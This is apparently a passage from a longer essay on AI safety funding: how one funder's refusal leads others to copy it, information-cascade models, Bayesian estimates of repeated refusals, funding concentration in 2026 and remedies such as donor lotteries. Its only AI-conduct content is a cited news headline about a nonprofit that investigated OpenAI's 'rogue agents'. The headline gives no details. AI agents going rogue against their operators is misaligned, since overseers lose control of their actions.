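Funders sometimes say publicly what did or didn't influence a decision. A Forum member suggested that Open Philanthropy couldn't risk being associated with AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, because of a leader's public stances. Eli Rose, who led Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team and had evaluated the camp, replied that its leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had not influenced the decision to decline funding. That made it more likely that Open Philanthropy had judged the camp on its merits.

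Nanda cited Rose's comment about Lightcone Infrastructure as an example of a funder clearing an organization of suspicion. Lightcone runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference site in Berkeley, and Rose had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to it. He explained that Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone because Good Ventures had left the area, and that he didn't know what it would have decided. Two surveys of people doing promising work on catastrophic risks, with about 200 and 350 respondents, had helped persuade him that LessWrong had done a lot of good. He thought people who shared Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably consider it one of their best options.

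Rose was more cautious about extra funding, guessing that the value of each additional dollar fell faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, which he called "a very made-up number". He had no strong view of Lightcone's other projects. Habryka has said that Open Philanthropy cut its funding for all of them, and Rose didn't make clear why in his comment. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that many of its former institutional funders still considered it cost-effective but had left or cut back because of political or institutional constraints.

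Private donors kept Lightcone going by giving more than $2.1 million in a campaign that ended in January 2025, just above the $2 million it thought it needed to avoid closing or making very deep cuts. For 2026, Lightcone expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* later showed $1,457,155. Neither Lightcone's survival nor CAIP's closure proves whether the organization had merit, because Lightcone could appeal to the readers of a large website, while CAIP had spent its time on congressional staff and turned to the public only as a last resort.

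Outsiders can easily misread an organization's lack of money, as one did with PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. A commenter on the Forum wrote that its fundraising challenges suggested the major funders were at least not particularly excited about it. Its director, Holly Elmore, replied that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had both supported it, and that it was not struggling by the standards of organizations at its stage. The commenter withdrew the point and explained that a funder's decision not to give could mean anything from strong opposition to almost having made a grant.

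Elmore also alleged that Open Philanthropy had given her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win. She offered no evidence of that motive in the exchange, and lukeprog's statement that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies counts somewhat against it. The former CAIP employee's milder theory was that some major funders trust AI companies to behave responsibly and so think it is too early to lobby for strict rules.

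The commenter had some reason to think money was short. PauseAI US had written that its funding was below expectations and would last only until the end of 2024. It then raised $100,000, enough for more than a third of 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a grant of $200,000. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many common sources of charitable money exclude political organizations, a reason for the difficulty that has nothing to do with quality. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still considered grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, but Gates founded such a group and is not a neutral judge.

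CAIP, Lightcone and PauseAI US are known partly because they asked the public for money. Applicants who gave up after a quiet refusal are much harder to find, including any whose projects would have been disasters, so these three cases can't show how often a refusal is a mistake. To estimate that, a researcher could take a funder's full list of refusals and compare the applicants who found money elsewhere with those the funder accepted, since both groups would have had the money to do their work. But the refused applicants in that comparison would all have appealed to some other funder, so they would probably look better than refused applicants in general.

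## How deference makes one funder's judgment self-reinforcing

A refused applicant usually asks another funder next, and that funder may take the first refusal as a reason to refuse too. The co-founder of a platform for AI safety projects said he had heard funders reason that something was probably wrong with a project if it fit what the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supports but the LTFF hadn't funded it. A third funder can then count two refusals against the applicant, although only one funder has looked at its work.

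Meanwhile, the applicant can't hire staff or finish projects without money, so a year later it has little to show and still no backers. Donors may read both facts as signs of a bad organization, but a good one in the same position would look much the same.

A small first grant can make a large difference here. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a summer programme that students ran as a side project. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now trains AI safety researchers in cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in the field. If every funder had said no in 2019, MATS would have had no alumni to point to in 2020. (Coefficient Giving picked MATS as a success story, so the case can't tell us how many similar projects died early.)

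### How copying starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an information cascade as a situation in which people who have seen others' decisions do best to copy them, whatever their own information suggests. For example, a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a manuscript should lean towards rejecting it too, and a referee at a third journal should lean further that way after a second rejection. Only rejections can cascade in this example, because an acceptance ends the process. But funders can copy approvals as well as rejections, because an organization can hold several grants at once.

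In their basic model, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and people decide one after another whether to back it. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability p. They can see earlier decisions but not the clues behind them.

The first person follows her clue. Suppose it is bad and she declines. If the second person's clue is also bad, he declines. If it is good, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he declines too. The third person should now decline even if her clue is good, because the two refusals outweigh it. The fourth person therefore can't infer her clue from her refusal, so he faces the same choice she did, and so does everyone after him.

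For a good project, the chance that the line eventually settles on refusal is:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

If each clue is right 70% of the time, a very long line of people deciding in turn would wrongly refuse 25% of good projects, only slightly better than the 30% that one person deciding alone would refuse. If nine people pooled their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 10% of the time.

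*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme case. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and everyone starts out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them then get a clue that B is better, but the one person whose clue favours A chooses first. The second person's clue cancels out the first person's, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A. Everyone else then goes to A too. If she had followed her own clue, the third person would have chosen B and the rest would have followed. Copying was sensible for her, but it hid her clue from the 98 people who chose after her.

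A large funder's skill can make deference more harmful. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies that person. If the first person were slightly less accurate than the others instead of slightly more, the second would act on his own information, which would leave everyone from the third person on better off. In AI safety, the funder with the most staff is often among the first that an applicant asks.

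Real funders don't fit the model exactly. As Linch noted, they often don't ask whether somebody else has already rejected a project, and they can't copy a refusal they haven't heard of. They can also vary the size of a grant, and cascades generally disappear from such models when people can choose any amount instead of just yes or no. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe 2002) argues that this objection doesn't defeat the model, because herds return once investors can choose when to act. Varying the grant size helps even less with refusals, since a project that narrowly missed gets the same zero as one the staff thought was terrible. Still, the evidence that AI safety funders copy each other is mostly anecdotal, and we can't learn from these models how often it happens.

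### Eight refusals, or one refusal eight times

The careful funder in the earlier invented example declined 40% of good applicants and 90% of bad ones. Suppose eight such funders review an applicant separately and all decline. Each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, so:

posterior odds = 30/70 × (0.4/0.9)⁸ ≈ 0.00065

After eight independent refusals, the chance that the applicant is good falls from 30% to about 0.07%. But if the last seven funders merely copied the first, the eight refusals provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance is 16%.

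| Separate reviews behind the eight refusals | Chance that the applicant is good |
|---|---|
| Eight | 0.07% |
| Four | 1.6% |
| Two | 7.8% |
| One | 16% |

A donor usually can't tell which row applies. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that all eight funders checked and that seven copied. His estimate should be about 11%, rather than the 8% he would get by averaging the two rows, because eight refusals in a row are themselves evidence of copying. They happen to 75% of applicants when funders copy and to only 30% when they check separately. Even a donor who starts out thinking there is just a 10% chance of copying should end up at about 3.5%, roughly fifty times higher than if he had ruled it out.

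Funders can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If eight funders all call the same former colleague of the applicant, their reviews may all repeat that one person's opinion. Some of CAIP's funders said that third parties had advised against it, but a donor had no way to tell whether there were several critics or only one.

### Many donors, one opinion

The AI safety researcher who hesitated to fund what Open Philanthropy had passed over was responding to a proposal for more mid-sized donors. He pointed out that if those donors defer to the largest ones, "you don't actually get a diversified donor base".

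*A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (Rowe, 2023) compares three ways for a charity to raise $1 million: $850,000 from one donor and the rest from smaller ones, $25 from each of 40,000 people, or $10,000 from each of 100. Rowe prefers the third because the charity could survive a few donors changing their minds, and if a large share of them left, that would be important evidence about its work. Both advantages depend on the hundred donors judging the charity independently. If they all follow one funder, they will all leave together, and their leaving will provide no more evidence about the charity than that funder's decision did.

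Rowe had seen how independent donors can give a group a track record before any institution approves of it. He started a small animal welfare group with about $300 a month of his own money. A gift of around $500 let it buy supplies or hire a contractor, and later gifts of a few thousand dollars each paid for its first real research projects. EA Funds granted it $40,000 only after that. After a merger, the group became Wild Animal Initiative, which a charity evaluator has named a top charity four years in a row.

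Many AI safety groups have been far from that position. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender who estimated the effects of Good Ventures' exits in late 2024 wrote that groups eligible for Good Ventures money often got about 80% of their funding from it. A group with a $1 million budget would lose $800,000 if such a donor left, and it might lose the other $200,000 too if its remaining donors deferred to that decision.

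Dependence on a funder can affect an organization's plans long before the funder turns down a request. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars runs a firm that advises donors and manages a small fund, and he warns readers to discount his argument accordingly.

Open Philanthropy wanted other funders to think independently. In its October 2025 call for more funders, shortly before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, it wrote that the field's philanthropic money was concentrated in it and Good Ventures, and that others could correct their blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors,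 had already been paying for some of that work. It raised its own technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A donor who had taken its modest giving in 2024 as a verdict on technical safety research would have been mistaken, and a fund that had made the same mistake would not have supported the work Open Philanthropy was slow to fund.

Deference can also reduce how much a group gets from the large funder. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted only a minority of their budget to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor could allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.

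### Why donors might defer anyway

Another technical AI safety researcher in the exchange under Rowe's post thought that deferring was often reasonable because grantmakers know what else the money could pay for, what might go wrong and whether something about the applicant looks suspicious. He thought the field was short of skilled technical grantmakers, not separate funders, and would rather have seen more people join Open Philanthropy. But he said he mostly shared its technical views, and new organizations might have looked better to him if he had strongly disagreed with those views.

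His point about staff has held up well. A 2026 Forum post, drawing on a Coefficient Giving grantmaker's estimate, put the number of people worldwide who seriously evaluate AI safety grants at 30 to 60. When the funder's technical safety team tripled in size, its grants grew by almost as much, and by its own assessment the good done per dollar stayed about the same. Evidently many good projects had gone unfunded because nobody had reviewed their applications. Adding staff at one funder would get such projects reviewed, but it would do less for projects that the funder's staff all tend to dislike.

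A second opinion can be useful even from a weaker judge. Suppose the careful funder in the invented example has declined an applicant, which now has a 16% chance of being good. A less skilled funder, which approves 50% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones, reviews it separately and says yes. The chance rises to 32%, slightly above what it was before either review. If the second funder had copied the first, the estimate would have stayed at 16%.

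### Concentration in 2026

The field is becoming less concentrated when measured by money alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin* from mid-2026 lists about $554 million of giving for 2025, of which $400 million, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving. Its forecast for 2026 is about $1.78 billion, with $1 billion, or 56%, from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that many of these figures are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving's own lower figure for 2025 would make its share that year about 70%.

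The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The bulletin expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 and counts only two staff members working on the subject, compared with 70 at Coefficient Giving. With so few people, it will have to make very large grants, hire quickly or rely on what others tell it. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the foundation compares notes with Coefficient Giving and hired a senior grantmaker from there for its disease programme. Neither fact proves that the foundation will defer to Coefficient Giving, and funders should compare notes, but some of its judgment may come from there.

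Much more money could eventually come from Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the company's employees take part in a programme for donating shares, which the company matches, and that TechCrunch estimated their pledges at about $23 billion in stock. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, though they can legally change their minds. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

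These donors could bring thousands of separate opinions to the field, including those of people who build AI systems and can judge technical work themselves. But they are busy, and many may leave the decisions to an adviser. Coefficient Giving is preparing for such donors and expanded its partnerships team from 2 people to 10 in 2025. If most of the new donors choose the same one or two advisers, a few people will still decide where the money goes.

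The new donors also share a financial interest in Anthropic. Some Forum members worry that the company's shareholders will pay for technical research and avoid campaigns to slow AI companies down. If so, a hundred donors could separately turn down a protest group because of the same financial interest or the same trust in the company. A fall in share prices would also hit these donors together. TNW points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies could shrink just when the companies most need scrutiny.

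### Sharing information without the copying

Donors can ask funders in private. A commenter on Rowe's post had found that most funders will tell a donor who is known in the community whether they decided against a project, and often why. The answer helps most when it contains a finding the donor can weigh, such as "They missed two deadlines on our last grant." Hearing only "we passed" mainly encourages the donor to copy the decision. Economic work by Bikhchandani and colleagues supports this, showing that when people can see each other's clues as well as their decisions, a long enough run of contrary clues will change the crowd's behaviour.

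But private conversations also spread criticism that nobody has checked. The platform co-founder's example was a rumour that an applicant is a drug addict. A longtime flatmate might know that the person only takes tiny doses of LSD, but neither the flatmate nor the applicant can correct a rumour that funders pass around in private. The co-founder wanted funding discussions to be public by default, with exceptions. That would expose some false rumours, but it would also put accusations about named people on the internet, and he was considering an anonymous channel for whistle-blowers that might attract more such accusations.

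A funder could instead publish a list of the applications it never evaluated, as one Forum member suggested. Donors would then know which refusals to ignore. But people could also work out which applicants the funder had evaluated and rejected, and some good applicants might decide not to apply rather than risk a public rejection.

Even a small disclosure of this kind could end a run of refusals. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public clue weaker than any one person's private clue can break a long-standing cascade, because the cascade rests on only the first few decisions. Learning that the first funder never opened the application would remove most of the reason for the refusals that followed. But they also show that vague public information released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative.

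Lewars would rather have more large funders, each with its own staff. He concedes that new ones would compete for the same scarce grantmakers, might hire people who all think alike, and would probably choose worse grants at first. He also takes the unilateralist's curse seriously, but thinks that fewer than fifteen well-run funders would be fairly safe from it. The number alone doesn't make them safe, because at the 10% error rate used earlier, there is a 77% chance that at least one of fourteen funders backs a harmful project.

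Lewars answers that such funders would compare notes. That helps, but it can also lead them to copy each other again. They could avoid some of this copying if each wrote down a judgment before hearing the others'. Banerjee finds something similar in his model, where people who don't yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Funders could then discuss their findings before any of them paid for a project that could do serious harm, while a lone enthusiast could go ahead with a harmless one.

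Small donors can also use a donor lottery, which a researcher who had consulted for Open Philanthropy argued for in a late 2016 essay. Instead of giving away $1,000, a donor buys a 1 in 100 chance of deciding where $100,000 goes. If the winner spends 100 hours on research, each entrant expects to spend only one hour, so it becomes worthwhile to interview staff, check claims and look into why others said no. But one person then decides where a hundred people's money goes, and what the other 99 know may go unused. The winner may also defer to a large funder, as the essay acknowledged. It suggested that donors who trust Open Philanthropy's judgment more than their own could fund one of its grantees and ask Open Philanthropy to reduce its grant by the same amount.

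Donors with first-hand knowledge have less need of a lottery. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2025) in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, advised people to give where they have local knowledge, partly because this avoids both information cascades and adverse selection. He called it "a great trade" when a donor knows that others haven't funded a project because they haven't heard of it. He suggested comparing notes with trusted individuals but worried about leaving too many decisions to large institutions. In the economists' model, too, a well-informed person who decides late in the sequence can break a cascade.

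First-hand knowledge has its own biases, since people tend to think well of their friends. Mowshowitz also warned donors about becoming targets for fundraising. He wrote that Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely to avoid making the decisions himself, so that he wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was after his money.
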